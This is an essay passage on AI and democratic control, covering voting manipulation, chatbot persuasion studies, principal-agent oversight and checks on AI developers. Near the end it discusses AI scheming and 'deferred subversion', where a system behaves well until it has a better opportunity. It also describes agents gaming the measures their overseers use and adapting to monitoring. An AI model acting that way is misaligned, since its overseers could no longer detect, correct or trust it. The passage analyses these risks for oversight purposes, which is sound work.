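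A procedural rule can limit the damage even if the others never look ahead. If the last vote must always be between the surviving proposal and the original division, no proposal can pass when a majority prefers the original. The $89 plan would then lose, because the second and third people would both rather keep their $30. The agenda setter could still get $59 by offering the second person $31. Letting anyone make the next proposal weakens her further.

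In the 1970s, the law professor Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott set the agenda for a flying club's vote on which aircraft to own. They ordered the questions to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it. They had planned ahead and controlled the agenda but had no unusual ability, which suggests that a modest advantage can be enough to steer the result when nobody else is thinking about the order of the votes.

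Choosing which options to put forward gives even more power than ordering them. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, describes one way to limit that power. Researchers used language models to write a short list of statements about a political issue, with a mathematical guarantee that the list represented the range of opinion in the group. Roughly, if the list has five statements, any like-minded group that makes up a fifth of the participants should get a statement it supports. Participants can check such a guarantee against their own views without understanding how the model wrote the statements.

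### Voting rules that nobody can manipulate

Voters can also gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose 45 people favor Lee, 35 favor Mora and 20 favor Nash, and Nash's supporters all prefer Mora to Lee. Lee wins if everyone votes honestly. If 11 of Nash's supporters vote for Mora instead, Mora wins by 46 to 45. To do this, they need to coordinate and to know how the others will vote.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that a voting rule must either let one voter always get her way or sometimes let a voter gain by misreporting her preferences. This holds for any rule that leaves nothing to chance, lets voters rank the outcomes in any order, and allows at least three outcomes to win. With two options, no voter can gain by misreporting her preferences in an ordinary majority vote.

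The theorem doesn't apply to the second-price auction described earlier because bidders can't rank outcomes in just any order; they all prefer paying less. Preferences are limited in a similar way in some votes. If three people name their ideal tax rates and the middle one becomes law, answers of 10%, 20% and 30% produce 20%. The person who wants 30% gains nothing by answering 90%, since 20% is still in the middle. This works when the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers those closer to their ideal, but many political choices don't fit on one scale.

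Another hope was that manipulation would be possible in principle but too hard to work out. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick found a voting rule for which counting the ballots is easy but finding a false ballot that helps the voter who casts it is NP-complete. Computer scientists know of no method that solves such problems quickly in every case, and they strongly suspect that none exists. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick also showed that a simple procedure quickly finds helpful false ballots under many common rules.

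In *AI's War on Manipulation: Are We Winning?* (2010), Piotr Faliszewski and Ariel Procaccia reviewed two decades of research on whether computational difficulty could protect elections from manipulation. Later results had weakened the hope that it could. A problem can be NP-complete because a few cases are extremely hard, even if most cases that come up are easy. Many of the hardness results also require a large number of candidates. Five candidates can be ranked in only 120 ways, so anyone who knows the other ballots can try every ranking.

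If computing how to manipulate a vote is laborious but possible, the difficulty stops ordinary voters but not whoever has the best software. A rule that anyone could manipulate might be safer than one that only a single party could manipulate, because the others could at least respond.

One ballot rarely decides a large election, so even a skilled manipulator needs to control many ballots. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the winner's lead would typically be around 1,000 votes. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2008 that, for a wide range of voting rules and random votes, the size a group needs to have a good chance of changing the outcome grows with the square root of the number of voters. Much smaller groups rarely can change it, while much larger ones often can.

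### Voters that can be copied

If AI systems could vote, copying them would create more votes. People can create new voters by having children, but that is slow and expensive, and the children may vote differently from their parents. Goldstein and Salib argue that neither limit would apply to AI systems, because they are cheap to copy and their makers can tune their preferences. AI votes could then far outnumber human ones, even if nobody set out to buy the election.

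Copies would also remove the reason to trust large majorities. A million identical systems that read the same evidence make the same mistakes, so counting all their votes is no more reliable than counting one.

Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI systems designed to do what a particular person wants, because their votes would only duplicate that person's. For systems with preferences of their own, they suggest capping the share of all votes that AI systems can cast. A law could also limit how many copies of a system anyone makes, or require new systems to have randomly varied political views or to hold basic liberal values.

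A cap on AI votes may, on its own, limit AI influence less than it appears to. Suppose AI systems cast 10% of the votes and all vote the same way. They decide the result whenever the human vote is closer than about 55.6% to 44.4%, and every American presidential election since 1988 has been closer than that. Randomly varying the systems' views would break up the bloc, so the cap seems to need the variation rule too. An inspector would then have to verify that the variation was real, which would be difficult if the maker understood the systems much better than the inspector. Denying the vote to systems that serve one person requires a similar judgement, because their owner would benefit from making them look independent.

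Goldstein and Salib argue that everyone should prefer rules against manipulating votes, since manipulation takes a lot of resources, may not work, and could destroy the benefits democracy gives everyone. But a company that expected to have the most computing power would have less reason to agree. Whether AI systems should vote at all depends partly on whether they have wellbeing that matters morally, a question Goldstein and Salib leave open.

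### AI representatives that vote for people

AI could also cast people's votes for them. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes trying this with people who own shares through investment funds. Fund managers usually vote on these investors' behalf without knowing much about what the investors want. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy in a pilot programme, only 2% of those eligible did so. Another proposal is to have about 150 randomly chosen investors meet and write guidelines, but that would leave out nearly all investors.

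In Fulay and colleagues' proposed system, each investor in a fund answers questions about her background and values, and a language model estimates the probability that she would support each proposal at a company's meeting. The fund multiplies each probability by the investor's share of the fund and adds up the results. It can then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority.

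A seemingly technical choice, such as how to count predicted votes, can decide the outcome. Suppose three investors own 52%, 30% and 18% of a fund, and the model puts their chances of supporting a proposal at 45%, 90% and 90%. Weighting these probabilities by ownership gives 67% support. If the fund first rounds each prediction to a yes or a no, which Fulay and colleagues also allow, support falls to 48% and the proposal loses. Whoever chooses the method after seeing the predictions has the same kind of power as a chair who sets the order of votes.

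Fulay and colleagues describe AI representatives as incorruptible but overlook whoever builds and runs them. If one model represents millions of people, a slight bias in it moves all their votes in the same direction. Fulay and colleagues do acknowledge that predictions may be less accurate for some groups than for others, and that investors who delegate everything may gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves.

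In a more ambitious version of the proposal, the representative votes as the investor would if she had much more time and knowledge. This resembles Brennan's idea of estimating how the public would vote if everyone were well informed. It might also help with agendas, since a capable representative could look several votes ahead for people who can't. A fund can test the simpler version by asking some investors how they would vote and comparing their answers with the predictions, but it can't test the ambitious version this way because the better-informed investor doesn't exist. If the representative votes against what an investor says she wants, she may not be able to tell whether it understands her interests better than she does or is serving somebody else's.

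## Persuasion and the independence of voters' judgement

Someone who can change what people believe before they vote can get the election result they want without controlling the agenda or the count. Gullible voters are the obvious targets, but even careful voters who know that a persuader is selecting the evidence are only partly safe.

### A prosecutor and a rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor chose and why.

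With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60 people, knowing that half of them are innocent.

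She isn't making a mistake by her own standard. If she acquitted these 60 people, she would free 30 innocent defendants but also 30 guilty ones. Either way she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as with no investigation. Only the prosecutor gained from the evidence, even though it was honest and she used it perfectly.

However clever he is, he can't get more than 60%. A rational judge's estimates of guilt have to average out to the 30% she started with. If she convicts a share c of defendants, and convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, then

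c × t ≤ 0.3, so c ≤ 0.3 / t.

A judge who convicts at 50% certainty (t = 0.5) would convict at most 60% of defendants, and one who requires 90% certainty would convict at most a third. The judge's starting beliefs and standard of proof determine this limit, so a superintelligent prosecutor would face it too. It would also apply to an electorate of rational voters who all saw the same report.

The limit holds only if the prosecutor cannot hide test results. Suppose a test always incriminates the guilty and wrongly incriminates 10% of the innocent. A judge who hears of one positive result puts the chance of guilt at 81%. But the prosecutor may have run the test ten times and reported only a positive result. If the errors are independent, 65% of innocent defendants will test positive at least once, so he convicts 76% of all defendants, and the true chance that a convicted person is guilty is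 40%. With enough tests he could convict nearly everybody without lying. David Rand, a senior author on two of the experiments on AI persuasion described below, says of chatbots in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

To protect himself, the judge therefore needs to know how the prosecutor selected his evidence, just as the share dealer needed to know how many of his customers were better informed.

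### Adding a persuader on the other side

Courts and elections normally let more than one side present evidence. Suppose the defendant's lawyer wants an acquittal and can also commission any investigation she likes. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) starts from the observation that a persuader can add to what the judge knows but can't take away what somebody else has revealed.

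For the defendants who are 50% likely to be guilty, the lawyer could commission a test that proves guilt in a few cases and leaves the probability just under 50% in the rest. The judge would then acquit nearly all of them. But the prosecutor would respond with further evidence that pushed some of these cases back up to 50%. As long as the judge is unsure, one side or the other can gain by revealing more, so the only stable outcome is that she learns the truth.

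This result is strong because neither persuader has to be honest by nature or care about justice. But it requires them to want opposite things, since two persuaders who both want convictions have no reason to reveal more than one would alone. The result also assumes that either side can commission any investigation.

A weaker defence may not reduce convictions. Suppose the lawyer can afford only one test, which she always runs, and it clears half of innocent defendants and no guilty ones. A prosecutor who knows this can design an investigation that incriminates 60 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30. The lawyer clears 30 of the 60, leaving 30 innocent defendants alongside the 30 guilty ones, and the judge still convicts 60 people. Convictions fall only if the test clears more than four in seven innocent defendants.

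The defence lawyer's evidence also has to reach the judge. If the judge sees only the prosecutor's evidence, the conviction rate goes back to 60%, however good the defence is. A company that runs the main source of news could have the same effect on voters by showing them only one side's evidence. In the version of their paper published in 2017, Gentzkow and Kamenica concluded that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general and depends on which investigations each side can carry out. Competing persuaders can leave their audience worse off than persuaders who work together.

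### How far chatbots move opinions

Real voters don't calculate like this judge, so we need experiments to learn how much AI can move them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate in real national elections. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The conversations moved their preferences by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of that shift remained more than a month later.

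The shift was about 10 points among roughly 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their 2025 elections. Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a policy shifted, compared with a group who had no persuasive conversation. Models shifted opinions most, by 10.6 points, when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when they were simply told to be persuasive. Instructions to appeal to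 the listener's moral values, or to ask questions and listen sympathetically, were less effective than the simple instruction.

Giving the model personal information about the listener added only about half a point. Lin and colleagues similarly found that removing personalisation from their chatbots made no significant difference to persuasion, but stopping the chatbots from using facts reduced the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

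Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, but two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of differences in their later training. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive. Using it raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Rivals may therefore find it easier to match a lead in persuasion than a lead in general ability.

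### Chatbots against champion debaters

These experiments mainly compared AI with no persuasion or with written messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with people who are good at persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in almost 19,000 text conversations, without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

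The human persuaders had strong incentives. The best of them could win prizes of up to £1,000, although ordinary members of the public were not eligible. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
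|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Next the researchers coached 43 of the debaters. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

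The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at a similar length and speed. Without that restriction, it wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

So the measured gap is largely in speed and volume, as in the trading races. A messaging platform could limit how much a persuader sends, but this would do little against a persuader with better arguments. The platform would also have to detect a persuader that opened a second account to evade the limit.

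In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased donations by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased them by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the conversation, there was also no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

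### What happens to accuracy and public debate

The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2025 study, when one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, while the average was 16%.

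The errors don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by about 5 points without making the models less persuasive. A developer could therefore probably make a persuasive chatbot more truthful with little loss of persuasiveness.

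Listeners give developers little reason to make their models more accurate. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The capability gap was therefore close to radical within the conversation, but it stays bounded for people who have fact-checkers they trust and pay attention to them.

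Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. The best systems might go to whoever has the most money. Or everyone might have access, but the companies that build the systems would decide which positions they argue for. They also think persuasive AI could spread influence more widely, because a small charity could afford a persuader that outperforms a professional fundraising team. People might end up better informed if the claims they hear are mostly true, or they might be overwhelmed.

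### Why elections might hardly change

The sceptics' best argument is that a campaign's chatbot would change few votes overall. The conversations about policy in 2026 typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to discuss politics with a machine for that long. Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to talk to its chatbot and 3% of those change their vote. The campaign gains 0.15% of the vote, or just 0.05% (one vote in 2,000) if only a third of the effect lasts until polling day. A rival with an equally good chatbot would cancel out that gain.

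Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising in real campaigns realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. They add that voters outside an experiment hear many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found shifts of only 2.5 to 4 points in its experiments, and no evidence that tailored messages or conversations worked better than a single generic message.

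The sceptics are probably right about campaign chatbots in the near future, but some of their arguments are weaker than others. Participants in the 2025 British study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message by the same model, which contradicts the smaller study.

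The argument that opposing persuasion cancels out depends on the two sides being independent. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If the company behind one of them tilted its answers slightly, rival campaigns that used the same chatbot couldn't cancel the effect. The tilt would also reach people who never chose to have a political conversation, and push their errors in the same direction. Nobody knows whether the effects of many small conversations over several years would add up, or fade as the effect of a single conversation does.

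### Could a superintelligence win any vote?

Some people expect a far larger effect. The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues mainly that whoever controls an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat any opposition by force. A commenter goes further, saying that a superintelligence could easily manipulate the public into any political outcome without breaking a law, so democracy would no longer really matter.

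No experiment has tested anything close to persuasion by a superintelligence. The strongest measured effect in the 2026 study is a shift of about 13 points that mostly disappears within ten months. If ten times the computing power adds 1.6 points, adding another 13 would take about a hundred million times as much. But that trend covers only larger models holding one short conversation with a stranger. A superintelligence could talk to everybody for years, influence them through their friends and newspapers, and affect which studies scientists carry out.

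The prosecutor's example is a reason to doubt the word "any". If voters reason well and know how a persuader selects its evidence, their starting beliefs limit what it can achieve, however intelligent it is. But voters would find it very hard to know how a superintelligence had selected its evidence, and without that knowledge the limit disappears.

Other commenters on the essay reply that there may be several superintelligences, which could police one another's attempts at manipulation. One reason this might work is that a rival wouldn't have to be the better persuader. To expose the prosecutor who ran ten tests, it would only have to find and publish the results he left out, which people could check without following either system's reasoning. One commenter also suggests that the public may be easier to move towards things it would want on reflection than towards arbitrary goals, which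 would give an honest rival an advantage.

The rivals would need access to the missing results and a way to reach voters that the manipulator didn't control. They would also need a reason to speak up, which they might lack if they wanted the same outcome or had agreed to keep quiet about each other. And they would have to be good enough at finding what was hidden. The prosecutor still got his 60 convictions when the lawyer was truthful but could clear only half of the innocent defendants.

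## Holding an agent to account that its overseers cannot follow

Voters who can't tell which of two persuaders is right can still look at how their lives have gone under the present government. In this sense, an election is a form of delegation in which the voters, as principal, give the government, as agent, a task to carry out. A principal who can judge the results and dismiss the agent doesn't have to understand its reasoning.

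Popper's argument for democracy, that it lets people remove a bad government without bloodshed, relies on this kind of judgement. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) also favoured a two-party system, in which voters can easily see who is responsible.

Goldstein and Salib expect this argument to become stronger. The less anyone knows about which policies will work, the more mistakes there will be to correct, and a dictator who lived for centuries could keep a bad policy in place far longer than any past ruler. But they don't consider whether a government could manipulate the signs voters use to judge it.

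### Setting the bar for re-election

In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Ferejohn (1986) worked out how voters should judge an official whose actions they can't see. In his model, results equal the official's effort multiplied by conditions outside his control, such as the state of the world economy. The official sees these conditions before deciding how hard to work, but voters see only the results. They re-elect him if the results reach a certain level.

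Suppose conditions are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and re-election is worth 10 units of effort to the official. With a bar of 5, he needs 10 units of effort when conditions are 0.5 and only 5 when they are 1. He doesn't try when they are below 0.5, so voters get results of 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5. The average falls to 1.6 with a bar of 2, because he usually meets it but produces only 2, and to 0.9 with a bar of 9, because he usually gives up.

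If voters could see the conditions, they could demand 10 units of effort every time and get an average result of 5. Because only the official can see them, voters get half of that. Ferejohn expected officials to keep more for themselves as their advantage in information grew.

He also concluded that voters should set the same bar at every election. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control: a comment*, found a mistake in his proof. If officials expect a lower bar later, staying in office is worth more to them, so they work harder now. In the version of the model that Gieczewski and Li solved, an official's chance of missing the bar starts at 50% and falls towards 32%.

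The bar works only if losing office hurts the official. An official who expects to return as soon as his successor fails has less to lose, so alternation between two parties may weaken the discipline that Popper wanted.

Divided voters have less control too. Suppose an official needs the support of two of three groups, and each group demands $50 a head. He can leave one group out, and that group would rather accept $40 than get nothing. The others then have to lower their demands or be left out. Ferejohn showed that voters can avoid this by judging the official on a single overall measure, such as national income, instead of on what each group receives.

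### An incumbent who can raise the score

Ferejohn's official can improve his results only by working. A more capable one might improve the measure without improving anything else.

Suppose voters keep any incumbent who scores above 50 on an index of living standards. Good incumbents average 60 and bad ones 40, but luck moves their scores up or down, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A bad incumbent then has about a 16% chance of surviving one election and a 0.4% chance of surviving three in a row. If bad incumbents can add 20 points to their scores, those chances rise to about 84% and 60%.

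| Incumbent | Average score | Survives a bar of 50 | Survives a bar of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, honest | 60 | 84% | 16% |
| Bad, honest | 40 | 16% | 0.1% |
| Bad, adds 20 points | 60 | 84% | 16% |
| Good, adds 20 points | 80 | 99.9% | 84% |

Voters who discover the manipulation might raise the bar to 70. That removes 84% of the manipulators, but it also removes 84% of the honest good incumbents. No other bar would separate the two groups, because their scores have the same distribution. The higher bar works only if good incumbents manipulate the index too, so it rewards the behaviour voters were trying to stop.

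A second measure that the incumbent can't influence would help, even if it were much less precise. Suppose an independent survey gives the same averages as the honest index but with twice the spread. Voters who ignored the index and applied a bar of 50 to the survey would keep a bad incumbent 31% of the time instead of 84%. They could do this without understanding how the incumbent had raised the index, but they would need to know that it couldn't influence the survey. An incumbent persuasive enough to make them doubt the survey could remove this protection.

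### When overseers see more and learn less

*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) shows that voters can end up worse off if they try to avoid the problem by watching what the government does as well as how things turn out. In the paper's main model, a politician serves one term and then faces an election, and the winner serves a final term. Some politicians are moderates, who do what the voter wants, and the rest are extremists. The voter either sees the policy or notices only how well off she is, which depends partly on luck.

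If she sees the policy, any departure from what she wants gives an extremist away. An extremist therefore either imitates a moderate perfectly or gives up on re-election and does exactly as she likes. She imitates if the second term's share of her total payoff is at least

1 / (5 − 3p),

where p is the chance that a politician is a moderate. If half of them are, the threshold is about 0.29. When the voter can't see the policy, even a small concession makes re-election slightly more likely, so the extremist compromises.

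Suppose half of politicians are moderates, the second term's share is 0.25, luck has a standard deviation of 1, and an extremist's favourite policy is 0.8 away from the voter's. An extremist chooses her favourite policy and loses the election if the voter can see it, but if the policy is hidden, she chooses one about 0.66 away from the voter's favourite and hopes for good luck. A voter who can't see the policy removes fewer extremists, but the compromise more than makes up for this. Her expected loss, measured by the squared distance between the policy and her favourite, is about 15% lower than if she could see it.

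When the second term matters more than the first, an extremist whose policy is visible behaves perfectly throughout the first. The voter learns nothing about her, re-elects her, and gets the extreme policy once she no longer faces re-election. Overseers of AI systems could face a similar problem. The main example in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is "scheming", in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals. The paper argues that economic theory had already defined what AI researchers now call "deferred subversion", in which a system behaves well until a better opportunity comes.

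Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita attribute the harm to how politicians adapt to better-informed voters, and don't conclude that voters should know less. In each of their models, more information would help if politicians kept behaving as before. A more capable agent would probably adapt more fully, so its overseers can't work out the value of a new monitoring tool from how the agent behaved before they had it.

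The voter would also do better if she could commit in advance to a rule for re-election. She can't, because on election day the first term is over and she cares only about the next one. A law could bind an oversight body to such a rule, for example by requiring that an AI system be suspended automatically after a certain kind of incident.

### What economists know about very capable agents

Economists have studied delegation for decades, and their models might show how much worse these problems become as the agent gets cleverer. They use the term "agency rent" for what an agent gains because the principal can't see everything it knows and does.

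The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that nothing in economic research on delegation supports the fear that more capable AI agents would leave people disastrously worse off. He thought it plausible that an agent who produces twice as much value also causes about twice as much loss through imperfect delegation, leaving the principal better off overall. Economists' models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and they still tend to find modest rents. Hanson also doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen would be worse off choosing cleverer people to run the kingdom.

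The usual principal-agent models assume that the principal, like the agent, is very clever. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson looked for exceptions when writing *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They report that they searched extensively and talked to several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They didn't explain how they searched, so they may have missed others.

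The principal in these models also knows everything the agent could do, even if she can't see what it has done. The child monarch doesn't, so she can threaten to punish a minister for stealing from the treasury, but not for using a scheme she has never thought of. Carlier and Davidson borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

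Hanson replied that economists can model this kind of ignorance, and that people who think it important should do so. Carlier and Davidson doubt that anyone would learn much from such models. If a modeler assumes that the agent has a harmful option the principal doesn't know about, harm follows almost directly from that assumption. But the model can't show whether a real AI system has such an option.

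Most of the models assume that courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if…*, objected that Hanson's argument depends entirely on the ability of institutions or rivals to stop agents from abusing their position. Carlier and Davidson think people would soon stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. That would protect people only if they noticed the broken agreements in time, and the example of the incumbent who manipulates the index is a reason to doubt that they would.

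Agency rents also don't measure what the agent later does with its gains. A dishonest steward may take only a modest amount each year and then use the money he has saved to hire soldiers.

Hanson claims that smarter agents don't cause more trouble "all else equal". But he also lists conditions that make delegation harder, including hidden information, agents with few substitutes, and agents who can easily coordinate, and a wide capability gap could create all of these. Competition might make delegation easier, because people can copy AI systems cheaply and have the copies bid against one another. The existing models therefore give little reason to be confident that losses from delegation would stay modest, but they don't show that the losses would be catastrophic either.

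### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

Rost approaches the question from political theory. He imagines giving a superintelligent system a limited public office, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Elected governments keep all other powers, can override or dissolve the office, and have to renew its mandate periodically. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds don't depend on it being hostile.

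He sets six tests and applies each one to an existing institution first. He calls a failure structural if it would persist no matter how people built the system.

| Test | What it asks | Existing institution | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | The COMPAS program in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
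| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The Roman dictatorship | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Non-domination | Can people contest its power over them? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' right to object to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
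| Resilience | Can the rest of the system cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Central banks are fairly accountable because one check can make up for another. If a bank's published minutes are hard to follow, legislators can still ask questions. If the answers are evasive, legislators can look at inflation and replace the governor.

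The Roman dictatorship shows how a powerful agent can accept limits. In an emergency, the Senate could have a dictator appointed for at most six months to preserve the constitution. According to tradition, Cincinnatus was appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks this worked because the dictator's advantage was limited, the people around him expected him to step down, and he would have suffered for refusing. Emergency powers have tended to last longer where these conditions were weaker.

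The first structural failure is in legitimacy. If citizens can't follow the system's reasoning, they can't tell whether they would accept its reasons. Judging it by its record may also be hard, because the system may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it could predict and influence the measures people use. Rost adds that the system might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still capture what people care about.

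The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The usual remedy for such power is to change the institution or replace the officials, but neither helps if the power comes from the gap in ability itself.

Subsidiarity fails because the office would tend to grow. Legislatures might give it more to do because it had done well, or it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards. The limits of any mandate are also vague. Existing safeguards are weak even among humans. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on strikes, and the Commission withdrew it, but said it did so only because the proposal lacked support among governments. The last structural failure is in resilience, because everything else comes to depend on a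 single authority.

Rost's most original claim is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together, because all three depend on the overseers' ability to judge the system for themselves. Suppose three checks each catch a serious abuse 80% of the time. An abuse would escape all three less than 1% of the time if the checks failed independently, but 20% of the time if they always failed together because the overseers couldn't understand what they were looking at.

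Rost's argument is conceptual. He doesn't measure how often real checks fail together, and he tries each test on only one institution. His central bank example also fits the claim less neatly than he suggests, because the legislators who question the bankers and those who judge their results rely on the same staff economists. So the checks may already share a weak point that matters little while the economists are good enough.

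Rost raises another objection himself. His tests come from theories that require citizens to understand and contest power, so a system defined as beyond their understanding seems bound to fail. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which shows that the tests can distinguish between cases, but not that the superintelligent case could have had a different result. He argues more convincingly that sorting the failures by what might fix them is useful even if the overall verdict was predictable.

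The assumption of a single authority matters more. Rost acknowledges that several systems with different objectives might check one another, which would help most with resilience and non-domination. The benefit would depend on whether the systems made different mistakes, and the nine models in Kohli's experiment were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

Rost also suggests confining such a system to fields where people can judge the results. People could then return to something like Ferejohn's bar for re-election, but they would again need a measure that the system can't influence.

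### Outside checks on AI developers

Staff economists help legislators judge a central bank. The nearest equivalent for advanced AI is the outside evaluator, who tests a company's models and reports what they can do.

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest legal duties. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents and access to a model, appointing independent experts to evaluate it, and fining the developer. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find qualified ones.

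A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires less. Large developers have to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. They also have to disclose what part outside evaluators played in assessing a new model, but they don't have to use any.

Much outside testing still depends on the developer's consent. Evaluators such as AISI and METR need the company to give them the model long enough before release to test it. They may also need a version without safeguards, a record of the model's reasoning, and facts about its training that only the company knows. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 relied partly on OpenAI's answers to questions about the model, and OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the report before METR published it.

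The legal duties depend on developers in other ways. A company must notice an incident and judge it serious enough before reporting it. A rule that holds a company to its own safety plan lets the company choose the standard, and in Ferejohn's model, officials who face an easy standard do only enough to meet it. A company that decides which tests outsiders see can mislead them even if every published result is true, like the prosecutor who ran ten tests and reported one.

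Better tools would reduce this dependence only partly. Rost notes that researchers can now pick out individual features inside large commercial models but can't yet explain the models' decisions, and that weaker supervisors can only partly oversee stronger models. Protection for employees who speak up and legal powers to demand access also help, because they give outsiders evidence that the company didn't select. If an evaluator could choose what to test and the company couldn't dismiss her, she would serve the public much as the independent survey served the voters, even if her tests were cruder than the company's.

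## Why the stronger party keeps to the rules: its need and fear of the weaker

Independent evaluators and elections work only if the stronger party accepts the results. A president who loses an election usually commands the army that could keep him in office. Several theories explain why he leaves anyway, and in most of them he needs the people who voted against him or fears what they could do.

### Elections as a show of strength

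In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski defends democracy for the reason Popper gave, that it allows a change of government without bloodshed. He begins with an imaginary country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. Its governments have no electoral reason to please anyone, because their conduct doesn't affect the toss. Both parties may still accept the result, because the loser can expect to win a later toss.

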